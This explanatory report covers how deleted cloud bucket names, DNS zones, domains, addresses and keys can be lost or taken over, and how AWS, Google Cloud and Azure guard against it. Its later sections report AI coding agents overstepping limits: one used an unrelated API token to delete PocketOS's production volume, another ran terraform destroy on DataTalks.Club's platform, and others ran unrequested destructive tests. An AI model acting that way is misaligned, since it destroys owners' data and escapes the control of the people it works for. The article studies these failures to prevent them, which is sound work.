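The reserved names that AWS introduced on 12 March 2026 have a fixed format. AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* gives this example:

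mybucket-123456789012-us-east-1-an

The customer chooses the first part, "mybucket". The rest consists of the customer's account number, the region and "-an".

The CDK's bucket names also contained an account number and a region, but S3 treated these like any other text, so anyone could create a bucket with another customer's account number in its name. With the new names, S3 rejects a request to create a bucket if the number in the name belongs to a different account, even after the customer has deleted the original bucket. Deleting the bucket still destroys its files, and the owner can recover them only from a backup.

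The new names cost nothing extra, but customers have to ask for them, because S3 still creates global names by default. Administrators can set a policy that blocks new buckets with global names. As of October 2026, the new names aren't available in AWS's Bahrain and UAE regions. They also leave less room for the customer's own text, because the added part takes up 26 of the 63 characters allowed in a bucket name in the region us-east-1.

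Each name also reveals the owner's account number, which Aqua Security advises customers to keep secret. In the CDK case, an attacker needed the number to work out which bucket to create. With the new names, knowing the number doesn't help an attacker, because S3 won't let them create the bucket.

Account regional namespaces don't cover existing buckets, because AWS doesn't let customers rename buckets. AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* tells customers who want to switch to create a new bucket, copy the files and update every reference to the old name. AWS then advises them to wait until requests to the old bucket stop and to keep it for a further grace period, suggesting 14 days.

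Two weeks is short for programs that run rarely. The report in the earlier example runs every 91 days, so it has only about a 15% chance of running in that time. AWS says the safest approach is to keep the old bucket indefinitely, even if it is empty. That may be the only safe choice for a bucket like "mozilla-games", which was still receiving requests years later.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud gives customers more time to recover the files in a deleted bucket. Its soft delete feature keeps deleted buckets and their files recoverable for 7 days by default, and customers can choose any period from 7 to 90 days or turn the feature off. According to Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets*, nobody can permanently delete a soft-deleted bucket before the period ends. Google also enforces the waiting period for deleting encryption keys.

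However, Google doesn't reserve the bucket's name during this period. If another customer creates a bucket with that name, the former owner can't restore the old one until the new one is gone. The former owner can't restore the files either, because they have to restore the bucket first.

Suppose a company mistakenly deletes a bucket on 1 June, with a soft-delete period of 7 days. On 3 June a stranger takes the name and keeps it. Google still has the company's files, but the company can't get at them, and on 8 June Google deletes them permanently. In the condition for recovery, D + R < U, U is whichever is shorter:

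U = min(soft-delete period, time until somebody takes the name)

A longer soft-delete period doesn't protect the files if somebody takes the name on the first day after deletion. Azure Key Vault avoids this problem by reserving a deleted vault's name for as long as the owner can recover the vault.

The former owner should therefore restore the bucket first, to secure the name, and then restore the files. The API requires separate steps for this because it restores the bucket empty. On Google's website the user can request both at once, but the files may take an hour or more to start coming back. According to Google Cloud, soft delete can't restore any buckets from a deleted Google Cloud project.

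Google also lets customers name a bucket after an internet domain, such as downloads.example.com. Only verified owners of the domain, or people they authorise, can create such a bucket, so strangers can't take the name as long as the company keeps the domain. Amir and Mulugeta (2025), in *How to combat bucket squatting in five steps*, recommend these names for important buckets. Like AWS, they advise customers to keep an empty bucket rather than delete it if they can't update every public reference to it. They also suggest keeping a list of deleted buckets, which would help a team judge what a lost name could affect.

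Azure requires a unique name for each storage account, which holds a customer's files and has its own web address. Unit 42 found that Azure stops other organisations from reusing a deleted account's name for several days, though Unit 42 doesn't give the exact number. During that time, the former owner can try to recreate the account before anyone else can take the name.

The block doesn't apply within the same organisation. Unit 42 deleted a storage account that was receiving logs and recreated it under another of the organisation's subscriptions. The logs then went to the new account. This worked only because soft delete was off, so Azure released the name promptly.

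The table shows who can take each kind of name as of October 2026.

| Name | Who can take it after deletion | When |
|---|---|---|
| S3 bucket, global name | Any AWS account in the same partition | Often within hours, sometimes after up to 72 hours |
| S3 bucket, account regional name | Only the same account | Once S3 has finished the deletion |
| Google Cloud bucket | Any Google Cloud customer | Even while the old bucket is recoverable |
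| Google Cloud bucket named after a domain | Verified owners of the domain and people they authorise | Even while the old bucket is recoverable |
| Azure storage account | The same organisation at first, then anyone | After several days for other organisations |

### The proposal never to reuse a name

Harris told TechTarget that AWS should prevent anyone from creating a bucket with a previously used name. In his view, this would eliminate the problem of abandoned buckets in S3. Customers wouldn't have to find every old reference, because a link to a deleted bucket would stay broken.

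He concedes that the rule would make S3 less convenient, for instance for customers who want to move a bucket to another account. One such customer asked in a comment on AWS's help page how long a name takes to become free.

A strict ban would also hurt customers who delete a bucket by mistake. They can now recreate it if they are quick enough, but under the ban they would lose the name immediately. AWS could avoid this by reserving a deleted name for the account that last used it, unless that account releases the name to transfer the bucket.

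A ban on reusing deleted names would make only short or meaningful names scarce. S3's rules allow at most 49,248 names of three characters, and someone could use these up by creating and deleting buckets. But there are about 5 × 10^18 possible names of twelve letters and digits.

In its statement to TechTarget, AWS didn't respond to the proposal but recommended unique names and the bucket owner condition. AWS can retire individual names, since it had already blocked the ones from watchTowr's study. Thirteen months after the study, AWS began reserving names for the accounts that create them, but only for new buckets whose owners choose this option.

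## How are DNS names lost after a deletion?

A DNS name can stop working because someone deletes the service it points to, the DNS records for its domain, or the domain registration. If only the service is gone, the owner can repair the name by editing one record. If the registration is gone and someone else has registered the domain, the owner may never get it back.

To find shop.example.com, a visitor's computer asks a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users. The resolver asks the .com registry, which lists all .com domains, for the name servers responsible for example.com. Those name servers hold the domain's zone, the full set of its DNS records. One of them sends the resolver the record for shop.example.com, and the resolver keeps a copy for a period called the time to live (TTL).

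### A deleted service behind a remaining record

Suppose a museum sells tickets at tickets.example.com. The shop runs on Azure App Service, which hosts web applications, and its name there is museum-tickets.azurewebsites.net. The museum connects the two names with a CNAME record, a DNS record that points one name to another.

In June an agent deletes the shop to save money but leaves its DNS record in place. In the simplest case, a stranger can then create an Azure app called "museum-tickets", and visitors to tickets.example.com see whatever the stranger publishes in that app.

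The museum can end this at any time by deleting the CNAME record or pointing it elsewhere, because it still controls its own DNS records. But it may permanently lose the name museum-tickets.azurewebsites.net, which matters only if other websites or programs use that name directly.

Correcting the record doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. Microsoft warns that websites often share cookies, the small files that keep visitors logged in, with all their subdomains. The stranger could therefore collect cookies from the museum's main site. The stranger can also obtain a valid certificate, just as the new holder of a released IP address can. If the dangling record directs email, the stranger may receive the museum's messages.

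### Hazy Hawk

*Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor* (Portal and Burton, 2025) describes an attacker who has taken over names this way since at least December 2023. Portal and Burton, who work for Infoblox, a company that sells DNS security, call the attacker Hazy Hawk.

Portal and Burton began investigating when the journalist Brian Krebs told them that the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) seemed to be advertising pornography. In February 2025, hundreds of web addresses had suddenly appeared on a CDC subdomain and in search results. The CDC had abandoned an Azure test site but kept the CNAME record that pointed to it. According to them, the attacker only had to open an Azure account and create a site with the same name.

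Hazy Hawk took over names from dozens of major organisations, including Deloitte, University College London and Australia's health department. It also took over the name of a French government website for the Olympic Games. The site's owners had shut it down after the event, as planned, but hadn't removed the DNS record.

The abandoned services belonged to at least seven providers, among them AWS, Cloudflare and GitHub. They included EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, where a machine's default public name contains its IP address. Hazy Hawk may therefore have obtained a reused IP address, something Frieß and colleagues never observed in their three-year study. Portal and Burton don't describe the EC2 cases in enough detail to show whether it did.

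Hazy Hawk used the names for ordinary fraud, not espionage. The links led through advertising networks to scams and fake apps, which varied with the visitor's device and location. Visitors using a VPN saw only the message "anonymous proxy detected", while those on a home connection reached malicious content. On a Honeywell subdomain, Hazy Hawk put up a simple home page about thermostats. An administrator who opens the home page, or checks a link through the company's VPN, may therefore see nothing wrong, which lengthens D, the time until somebody notices.

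Portal and Burton believe finding these names takes a lot of manual work and access to commercial DNS data. That probably limits the number of attackers, but it didn't stop one who apparently only wanted to make money from scams.

### Limits on reusing service names

Azure now makes this kind of takeover harder. When a customer deletes an App Service app, Microsoft temporarily reserves its azurewebsites.net name for the customer's tenant, the directory that contains all the organisation's users and subscriptions. The museum could recreate its app under the old name during this period, but a stranger couldn't. Unlike in an ordinary race loss, the name is therefore safe at first. The reservation is automatic, but Microsoft says only that it gives the customer "some time", so the museum can't plan around a known deadline.

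The CDC's abandoned site also had an azurewebsites.net name. Portal and Burton don't say when the CDC deleted it, so the reservation may have expired, or the deletion may have come before Microsoft introduced the reservation rule. Either way, the reservation doesn't make an old dangling record safe.

A second protection, which doesn't expire, is a DNS text record containing a verification ID for the museum's Azure subscription. Once the museum publishes it, Azure refuses to connect tickets.example.com to an app in anybody else's subscription. Microsoft's instructions are inconsistent about whether a stranger could still create an app called "museum-tickets", but according to all of them, the stranger wouldn't receive the museum's visitors. An agent tidying up DNS records could easily assume the text record is unnecessary and delete it, which would remove the protection.

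Azure DNS also has alias records, which are tied to the resource they point to. If somebody deletes the resource, the record becomes empty, which leaves nothing to take over. Alias records work for only a few kinds of resource, which include public IP addresses but not App Service apps. For public IP addresses with a DNS name, Microsoft has also introduced an option that stops a stranger from re-creating the name to take it over.

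At AWS, the account regional names for buckets serve the same purpose. Where a provider has no such rule, the customer has to change the DNS record before deleting the service. Microsoft gives the same advice for App Service despite the reservation. It also suggests putting a delete lock on any resource with a custom DNS name, so that somebody must remove the lock, and ideally check the record, before deleting the resource.

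### A deleted zone

A zone contains the records for a whole domain, so losing one can take down the website, email and every subdomain at once. AWS runs its customers' zones in its Route 53 service. AWS's *DeleteHostedZone* states that a customer can't undelete a zone and has to create a new one.

Route 53 deletes a zone only if it contains no records other than the SOA record, which holds administrative details, and the NS records, which list the zone's name servers. AWS creates both kinds by default. The customer must also turn off DNSSEC, which uses signatures to let resolvers check whether a DNS answer is genuine. Otherwise the call returns an error. Google Cloud's *gcloud dns managed-zones delete* likewise works only on a zone with no records other than SOA and NS.

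Like Azure's separate purge call, this rule prevents accidental deletions better than deliberate ones based on a mistaken belief. An agent that mistakenly thinks the zone is obsolete may treat the error as an instruction to delete the records first. At Google, one request can delete up to 1,000 records, which is enough to empty most zones.

The domain has stopped working by the time the zone is empty, but an owner who has a copy of the records can put them back into the same zone, and the name servers don't change. AWS therefore recommends deleting the records rather than the zone if a customer only wants to stop traffic to a domain.

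Deleting the zone makes the repair harder. According to AWS, every zone gets four name servers, and a second zone with the same name gets different ones. Even if the museum recreates its zone perfectly from a backup, the registry still lists the old name servers, which no longer answer queries about example.com, so resolvers can't find the new ones. The domain stays down until the museum gives the new name servers to its registrar, the company it registered the domain through, and the registrar passes them to the registry. AWS says the change can take up to 48 hours to take effect.

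This step can also be difficult for organisational reasons. The person who manages the zone may not have access to the registrar account, which could belong to the marketing department or to a consultant who left years ago. An agent that can recreate the zone may be unable to finish the repair for the same reason.

AWS customers can create a reusable delegation set, a fixed group of four name servers that several zones in one account can share. A recreated zone could then presumably use the old name servers, so the customer wouldn't need to change them at the registrar. But AWS doesn't mention an exception for these sets when it describes how it protects deleted zones, so it is safer to test this on an unimportant domain before relying on it.

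Google Cloud divides its name servers into five groups shared by all customers and assigns each new zone to one of them. A recreated zone is not guaranteed to return to its old group. If it doesn't, the owner has to update the registrar's entry, which would happen four times out of five if Google chose groups at random. Under Google's procedure for moving zones between groups, customers first export their zones to another DNS service and later restore them from there, so they have to supply the copy themselves.

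### How a stranger can claim a deleted zone

A domain's delegation is the registry's list of name servers for that domain. If the owner deletes the zone but the delegation stays, resolvers keep sending queries to name servers that no longer have the domain's records. Another customer of the same DNS provider may then create a zone with the same name. If the provider assigns it one of the old name servers, that customer controls where the domain's visitors and email go.

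AWS's *Protection from dangling delegation records in Route 53* describes how the service protects the names of deleted zones from strangers. When someone creates a zone with the same name as a deleted one, Route 53 checks whether the parent domain still lists the old name servers. If it does, Route 53 won't assign any of them to the new zone. This rule appears to apply to the former owner as well, who would then have to change the delegation after recreating the zone.

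The owner can accidentally remove this protection during a repair. Suppose the museum deletes the delegation to stop the errors, and an employee then re-enters the four old name servers from last year's notes before anyone creates a new zone. AWS dropped its hold when the delegation disappeared, so it may assign those name servers to a stranger's zone. The safe order is to create the new zone, look up its name servers, and only then change the delegation.

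AWS also can't protect a customer who delegates a domain to Route 53 name servers that never hosted a zone for it, because only deleting a zone triggers the hold.

A company that wants to retire a subdomain with its own zone should first remove the delegation from the parent zone, then wait for the delegation's TTL to expire before deleting the subdomain's zone, according to AWS's *Deleting a public hosted zone*. Until the TTL expires, resolvers may still use cached copies of the delegation, which someone could exploit if the zone were already gone.

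Xebia has described how a stranger can claim a deleted Google Cloud zone if the delegation remains. Google requires proof of domain ownership only for a zone that would occupy the last free group of name servers. An owner who notices the mistake should therefore correct or remove the delegation immediately, even if they haven't yet found a copy of the records.

Attackers exploit ownerless delegations much more widely than abandoned cloud services. Portal and Burton say that Infoblox's sampling finds thousands of potentially vulnerable domains every day, and that attackers have hijacked tens of thousands of domains since 2020. These figures cover many DNS providers, not just AWS, and many of them may have weaker protections than AWS.

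A provider can also refuse to delete a zone that is still in use. smoxy's *Delete a domain* describes a small provider's API that removes a zone with all its records in one call, but rejects the call if the domain's delegation still points to smoxy. If the API can't look up the delegation, it doesn't delete the zone. An agent that wrongly believes a domain is unused would get an error and would have to change the delegation before it could delete the zone.

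### A deleted domain registration

A company registers example.com for a fixed number of years and loses it if it doesn't renew or if someone deletes the registration. For generic domains such as .com, most registries follow a sequence set by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. ExactHosting's *Domain Redemption and Recovery Process* gives its final stages:

1. During the redemption period, the former owner can recover the domain for an extra fee.
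2. During pending deletion, nobody can recover it.
3. After release, anyone can register it.

The owner of a deleted domain can recover it during the redemption period, which normally lasts 30 days. Pending deletion follows and usually lasts five days, after which the name is released. If someone deletes a .com domain on 1 June, the owner has until about 1 July to recover it. From about 6 July, anyone can register it, and the original owner has no advantage over other applicants.

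The sequence also applies when customers cancel a domain themselves, according to iwantmyname's *Domain Restore Pricing*. But a deletion leaves less time than a missed renewal. According to AWS, the owner of an expired .com domain at Route 53 can renew it for 44 days after the expiry date and then restore it until day 75. The owner of a deleted domain doesn't get the 44-day renewal period.

A generic domain deleted within five days of registration has no redemption period and becomes available to everyone immediately. If an agent registers a domain for a new project on Monday and deletes it on Wednesday, thinking it has finished a test, someone else could register the name right away.

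### Deleting a domain at AWS and Google Cloud

Route 53's call for deleting a domain needs only the domain's name as input. AWS's *DeleteDomain* says that the deletion is permanent and that the registry might hold the name "for a brief time". This suggests less chance of recovery than the usual rule for .com, which gives the customer 30 days to pay for restoration.

Two obstacles can prevent a mistaken deletion. AWS's *Deleting a domain name registration* tells customers to turn off the domain lock, a setting that prevents unauthorised transfers, before deleting a domain. For some domains, AWS also emails the registered owner, who has to approve the request. If the owner doesn't respond, AWS must cancel the deletion, possibly after only one day. The domain is therefore kept if nobody acts, unlike data encrypted with a deleted key. This protection depends on a person reading the email, so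 it helps little if the agent also manages the inbox.

To undo a deletion, the customer opens a support case and agrees to a price that may be much higher than the registration fee. AWS's *Restoring an expired or deleted domain* explains that AWS forwards the request to Gandi, a registrar in Paris that handles these requests on weekdays. In rare cases the process takes a week or more. With R at a week and U at 30 days, the customer has to notice the deletion within about three weeks.

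Google Cloud says that since January 2024 its delete call has worked only on domain registrations that have expired, failed or moved elsewhere, so it can no longer remove an active one. The call clears the entry from the customer's list and doesn't start the redemption period. For domains that have moved, Google Cloud's *gcloud domains registrations delete* also requires the expiry date to have passed.

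Someone could still make a Google Cloud customer lose a domain more slowly, by turning off automatic renewal. Nothing visible happens until the registration expires, perhaps eleven months later. Google Cloud also advises customers to transfer their domains to another registrar before deleting the project that contains them, because they may otherwise lose access.

### Country domains

Each country's registry sets its own rules, and some give the owner hardly any time to recover a deleted domain. A .uk domain disappears within a few days of its owner cancelling it, according to AWS, and anyone can then register it. AWS customers have to cancel .uk domains on the website of Nominet, the .uk registry, so Route 53's delete call doesn't put those domains at risk.

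Webspine's *Restoring a Deleted Domain Name from the Redemption Grace Period* states that a deleted .ru domain becomes available immediately, while a .nz domain stays unavailable for 90 days. Webspine resells domains and isn't the authority on these rules, so an owner should confirm them with the registry. A company that uses example.com and example.ru for the same service could have a month to recover example.com but no time to recover example.ru.

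The new owner of a domain can create any subdomain and receive any email sent to the old addresses, which may include password resets for the former owner's other accounts. Other organisations' records may also point to the domain. Portal and Burton recount how a subdomain of MSN, Microsoft's web portal, still pointed to a separate domain that had been used for an old promotion and was no longer registered. A spammer registered that domain for a few dollars and could then send email as MSN.

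The table shows the main cases as of October 2026.

| What somebody deletes | How the owner repairs it | Time limit | Who else can take the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure App Service app | Correct the DNS record, or recreate the app | None for the record, unpublished for the app's name | Any Azure customer after the reservation ends |
| Route 53 zone | Recreate the zone from a copy and change the delegation | None while the owner keeps the domain | Normally nobody while AWS's hold lasts |
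| Google Cloud DNS zone | Recreate the zone from a copy and usually change the delegation | None while the owner keeps the domain | Another Google Cloud customer while the delegation remains |
| .com registration | Pay for restoration | 30 days | Anyone after release |
| .com registration less than 5 days old | Register it again | Until somebody else does | Anyone immediately |
| .uk registration | Register it again after release | Until somebody else does | Anyone within a few days |

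### Why the fault and the repair appear late

Resolvers keep using their stored answers until the TTL runs out, so a deleted record continues to work for some users. If resolvers fetched the record at random times, then

share of resolvers still giving the old answer = 1 − (time since deletion / TTL).

With a TTL of 24 hours, three quarters of resolvers still return the old answer 6 hours after the deletion, and half still do after 12. The first complaints may come from a few users in different places, which looks more like a network problem than a deletion. The person who made the mistake may test the website right away and find that it still works.

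The repair is delayed in the same way. Suppose an agent deletes the museum's zone at 9:00 on Monday. At noon the team creates a new zone, and the registry updates the delegation immediately. A resolver that stored the old delegation at 11:59, with a TTL of 48 hours, may keep querying the old name servers until 11:59 on Wednesday, while users of another resolver could reach the website at 12:01 on Monday. Google Cloud's *Update your domain's name servers* warns customers to expect this delay.

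A team that doesn't know about the delay may think the repair has failed and change the delegation again, which starts another round of waiting. It is better to query the new name servers directly. If they answer correctly and the registry lists them, the remaining failures should end without further changes.

A shorter TTL helps users notice a mistake and see the repair sooner. The owner has to set it in advance, since resolvers follow the TTL they received with their stored copy. However, a longer TTL can keep a website reachable through a short failure of its name servers. The owner can shorten only the TTLs in their own zone, while the registry sets the TTL of the delegation.

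## Which of these losses can an agent cause with a single API call?

An agent can release a static IP address or the name of an empty bucket with a single API call, and the owner may never get it back. It can't destroy an ordinary encryption key at AWS or Google Cloud this way, because the customer has at least 24 hours to cancel the deletion. A command that bundles many calls gets past most other obstacles, but not an enforced waiting period.

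### The single-call test

A loss counts as caused by a single API call if one successful request, from an identity that already has the necessary permission, leaves the customer with no certain way to undo it. Immediate and race losses count, but deadline losses don't.

The permission needn't be one that anybody meant to give the agent, which may have found an administrator's access token in a file.

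The table applies the test to the deletions covered so far, as of October 2026.

| Call | What must already be true | Immediate effect | Last moment for undo | Undo | Class of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, schedule a KMS key for deletion | The key isn't already scheduled | The key stops working | 7 to 30 days later | Cancel, then enable | Deadline |
| Google Cloud, destroy a key version | The version has a waiting period | The version stops working | 24 hours to 120 days later | Restore, then enable | Deadline |
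| Google Cloud, destroy an import-only key version | Its creator set the wait to zero | Google destroys the material | None without a copy | Import the copy | Immediate without a copy |
| AWS, delete imported key material | The key uses imported material | The key stops working | None without a copy | Import the copy | Immediate without a copy |
| Azure, delete a key or vault | Nothing | The key or vault stops working | 7 to 90 days later, or until somebody purges it | Recover | Deadline |
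| Azure, purge a key or vault | Somebody has deleted it, and purge protection is off | Permanent deletion | None | None | Immediate |
| AWS, delete a secret with the force option | The secret has no replicas | Permanent deletion | None | None | Immediate |
| Google Cloud, destroy a secret version | No delay is set (the default) | Permanent deletion | None | None | Immediate |
| AWS, release an Elastic IP address | It is detached, or in a default VPC | The address returns to the pool | When another customer takes it | Request the same address | Race |
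| Google Cloud, release a static address | No machine is using it | The address returns to the pool | None | None | Immediate |
| Azure, delete a static address | It is detached | The address returns to the pool | None | None | Immediate |
| AWS, delete a bucket with a global name | The bucket is empty | S3 starts to free the name | When another customer takes the name | Create the bucket again | Race |
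| Google Cloud, delete a bucket | Soft delete is on | The name becomes free | 7 to 90 days later, or when another customer takes the name | Restore | Race |
| Azure, delete an app or storage account | Nothing | The service stops | When another customer takes the name after the reservation | Create it again | Race after a reservation |
| AWS or Google Cloud, delete a DNS zone | Only the default records remain | The name servers stop answering for the domain | None while the owner keeps the domain | Create the zone from a copy and correct the delegation | Outage only |
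| AWS, delete a .com domain | The lock is off, and the owner has approved if asked | The registration ends | Usually 30 days later | Support case and fee | Usually deadline |

Eight of the 16 calls meet the test, and two more do if the customer has no copy of the key material. Of these ten, only the Azure purge can destroy a key that the provider generated.

The .com domain and the Azure app are hard to classify because AWS doesn't promise the usual 30 days for the domain and Microsoft doesn't publish how long it reserves an app's name.

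### Losses that depend on an earlier step

A single call that schedules a key for deletion fails the test, but it is enough to cause the loss of the data if nobody intervenes for a month.

A single call that deletes an Azure key can cause permanent loss well before the vault's retention period ends. An Azure SQL database that uses the key loses its point-in-time restore history if the key isn't recovered within 30 minutes, however long the retention period is. If an agent deletes the key at 2:00 in the morning and the team recovers it intact at 8:00, the database has already lost that history.

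Destroying a working Azure key takes two calls, one to delete it and one to purge it, but an agent needs only the purge call if someone else has already deleted the key. Suppose an employee deletes the wrong key at 9:00 and goes to look up how to recover it. At 9:05 a cleanup agent lists the vault's deleted keys and purges them all, so the employee can no longer recover the key.

The rule that a bucket must be empty protects buckets in use, because an agent would have to delete the files first, but not the empty buckets that AWS advises customers to keep so that nobody else can take the name. To an agent looking for unused resources, a bucket with no files and little traffic looks like a leftover. So do static addresses that a company keeps in reserve.

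An agent that deletes imported key material can't find out from AWS whether the loss is permanent, because any copy is outside AWS. The same call, with the same permission and the same reply, can therefore cause a short outage if a copy exists or the loss of all the data encrypted under the key if none does.

### One command, many calls

If a provider requires the customer to detach an address or empty a bucket before deleting it, a single call can't delete it. A program can still do so by sending the calls in the right order, but no sequence of calls lets it skip a seven-day waiting period.

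The simplest example is the force option for removing buckets in AWS's command-line tool. It deletes the files in an S3 bucket and then the bucket itself. If versioning is on, the option leaves older versions of the files in place, so deleting the bucket fails and the owner keeps the name.

Terraform, a widely used program for managing cloud infrastructure, creates the resources that users describe in text files and lists them in a state file. A single command, "terraform destroy", deletes everything on that list. It detaches an Elastic IP address before releasing it, and removes the DNS records it manages before deleting their zone. Terraform normally asks for confirmation first, but users can turn that off with the auto-approve option.

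Terraform can't skip AWS's waiting period for keys, because like any other caller it can only schedule a KMS key for deletion. It may be able to skip Azure's retention period. Terraform's Azure plug-in has a setting that purges keys and vaults during a destroy, and this has traditionally been on by default. If purge protection is off and Terraform has the purge permission, one command can delete a key and skip the 90 days.

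Azure and Google also offer bundles that the customer starts with a single API call. An Azure resource group is a container for related resources, such as a machine, its disk and its address. When a customer deletes the group, Azure deletes the contents and works out the order itself. An address attached to a machine in the same group is deleted too. Deleting that address directly would take at least two calls, so deleting the group can meet the strict test where deleting the address alone would not. A vault in the group is only soft-deleted, but if the group no longer exists, the customer has to create one with the same name before recovering the vault.

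Deleting a Google Cloud project shuts down everything in it. The customer has 30 days to restore the project, but Google may delete some of its contents sooner, particularly stored files. If the customer has chosen a 120-day waiting period for a key, that period might not outlast the project.

| Command | Obstacles it gets past | Delays that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Forced removal of an S3 bucket | The bucket must be empty | None |
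| Terraform destroy | Addresses must be detached, and DNS zones must have no extra records | Waiting periods for AWS and Google Cloud keys, and Azure's retention period if purge protection is on |
| Deletion of an Azure resource group | Addresses must be detached | Azure's retention period for vaults, until somebody purges them |
| Deletion of a Google Cloud project | The customer must delete each resource separately | 30 days for the project, less for some contents |

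Terraform sends its calls a few at a time from the user's machine, so stopping the program early saves any resources it hasn't reached. Azure and Google carry out deletions on their own servers, so a deletion continues even if the agent that requested it is stopped.

Bundling also makes race losses harder to repair, because the owner has to win every race. If each address has the same chance p of still being free, and the chances are independent, then

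chance of recovering all n addresses = p^n.

In the earlier example with a million free addresses, one address has a 98% chance of still being free an hour after AWS's 30-minute delay ends, and 62% after a day. An owner who loses five addresses has a 90% chance of recovering them all after an hour, but only 9% after a day.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. About 30 hours after the incident, its founder, Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. At that point, he still thought the data might be lost.

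On 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.

The agent needed an API token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domain names, but Railway accepted it for every operation. The agent sent one call, "volumeDelete", with the ID of the volume that contained the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

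When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the volume belonged only to staging. The agent generated this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the call. Such a guess would have been easy to get wrong, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and didn't mention an environment.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could restrict a token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers and that customers have been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token for the whole account. The narrower tokens he describes limit where the holder can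 act, but Crane wanted to restrict the actions themselves, so that a token for domain names couldn't delete a database anywhere.

Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the loss of the backups differently. Crane says Railway kept them on the same volume, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the call also deleted the backup entries, which made the backups look unavailable on the website. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

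In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the user sungkhum asked what the company would change. Someone who appears to work for Railway replied that the API call now has the same 48-hour grace period as the website. A single call could therefore cause this loss at the time of the incident, but no longer can.

The 48 hours would very likely have been enough for PocketOS. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so D in the condition for recovery was tiny. The deletion became a crisis only because there was no U.

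PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, car rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still charging them.

Tom's Hardware reported that Crane announced on 27 April that the data had been recovered. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all of it back, but doesn't say whether the copy came from Railway's disaster backups.

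The timing explains why published versions of the story conflict. For instance, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Both details fit Crane's first post better than the final outcome. Thirty hours had passed when he wrote it, but his customers were already working again with the old backup, and Railway later recovered the missing data.

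### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Two months earlier, another agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, had deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev blames himself more than the agent.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS. To save an estimated $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that managed the course platform, although the agent had advised him to keep the two separate. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to create it again.

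Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it was working, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and told the agent about it so it could compare the two sets of resources.

The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. It then said it would run terraform destroy, because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue. But the old state file listed the course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, instead of the duplicates.

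The platform went down at about 11 pm. The database and the automated snapshots were gone, along with the private network, the load balancers and the machine used for administrative access. AWS had logged a backup at 2:00 that morning, but Grigorev couldn't open it.

He paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and got a reply in about 40 minutes. AWS confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but it also found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his account. After a phone call and an internal escalation, AWS restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

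The agent's command was correct for the list it was given, so Grigorev would have learned nothing new from a confirmation prompt that showed only the word "destroy". He would have had to read the names of the resources to notice the problem.

The snapshot could easily have been unreadable. If the database had been encrypted with a KMS key from the same state file, Terraform would have scheduled that key for deletion in the same run. AWS could still have restored the snapshot the next day, but Grigorev would have had to find and cancel the pending deletion before he could use the data.

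### No public case involving a key, address or name

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report of an agent permanently destroying a cloud encryption key or causing its owner to lose a static IP address, bucket name or domain. The known incidents involve databases and files.

*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects similar complaints from July about OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. One user said it had deleted nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup. Another lost a production database when the model ran destructive tests he hadn't asked for. According to Vaughan, all the users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach.

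DataTalks.Club probably lost some network addresses and names in the deletion. AWS assigns a new public name to every load balancer, and the administrative machine may have had a temporary public address. Grigorev says in an interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that Terraform also managed the platform's DNS records. He reports no lasting trouble. He rebuilt the infrastructure fairly quickly with Terraform and merged several load balancers into one as he did so. If partner companies had listed the old addresses in their firewalls, replacing those addresses might have taken longer than restoring the database.

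The lack of reports doesn't show that such losses don't happen. A deleted database causes an outage within seconds, while the agent's owner is still watching. An address released from an idle machine, or a key that protects only old backups, may not be missed for months. The log will show which credentials were used, but if the agent was using an employee's token, its call will look the same as one the employee made. Owners who notice a pending key deletion and cancel it also have little reason to report it.

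### How often agents take destructive actions in tests

Developers test a model for destructive behavior before they release it, and publish some of the results in system cards, their reports on a model's abilities and safety. Companies use different test scenarios, so their rates of destructive behavior aren't comparable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, less than three weeks before the PocketOS deletion. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, gives the failure rates in a test of destructive actions in production systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 25.0% of cases and Mythos Preview in 0.8%. Opus 4.6, the model at PocketOS, failed in 8.2%, so Anthropic had measured this kind of failure in the model before the incident. The rate applies to the test and not to everyday tasks, most of which offer no opportunity for such damage.

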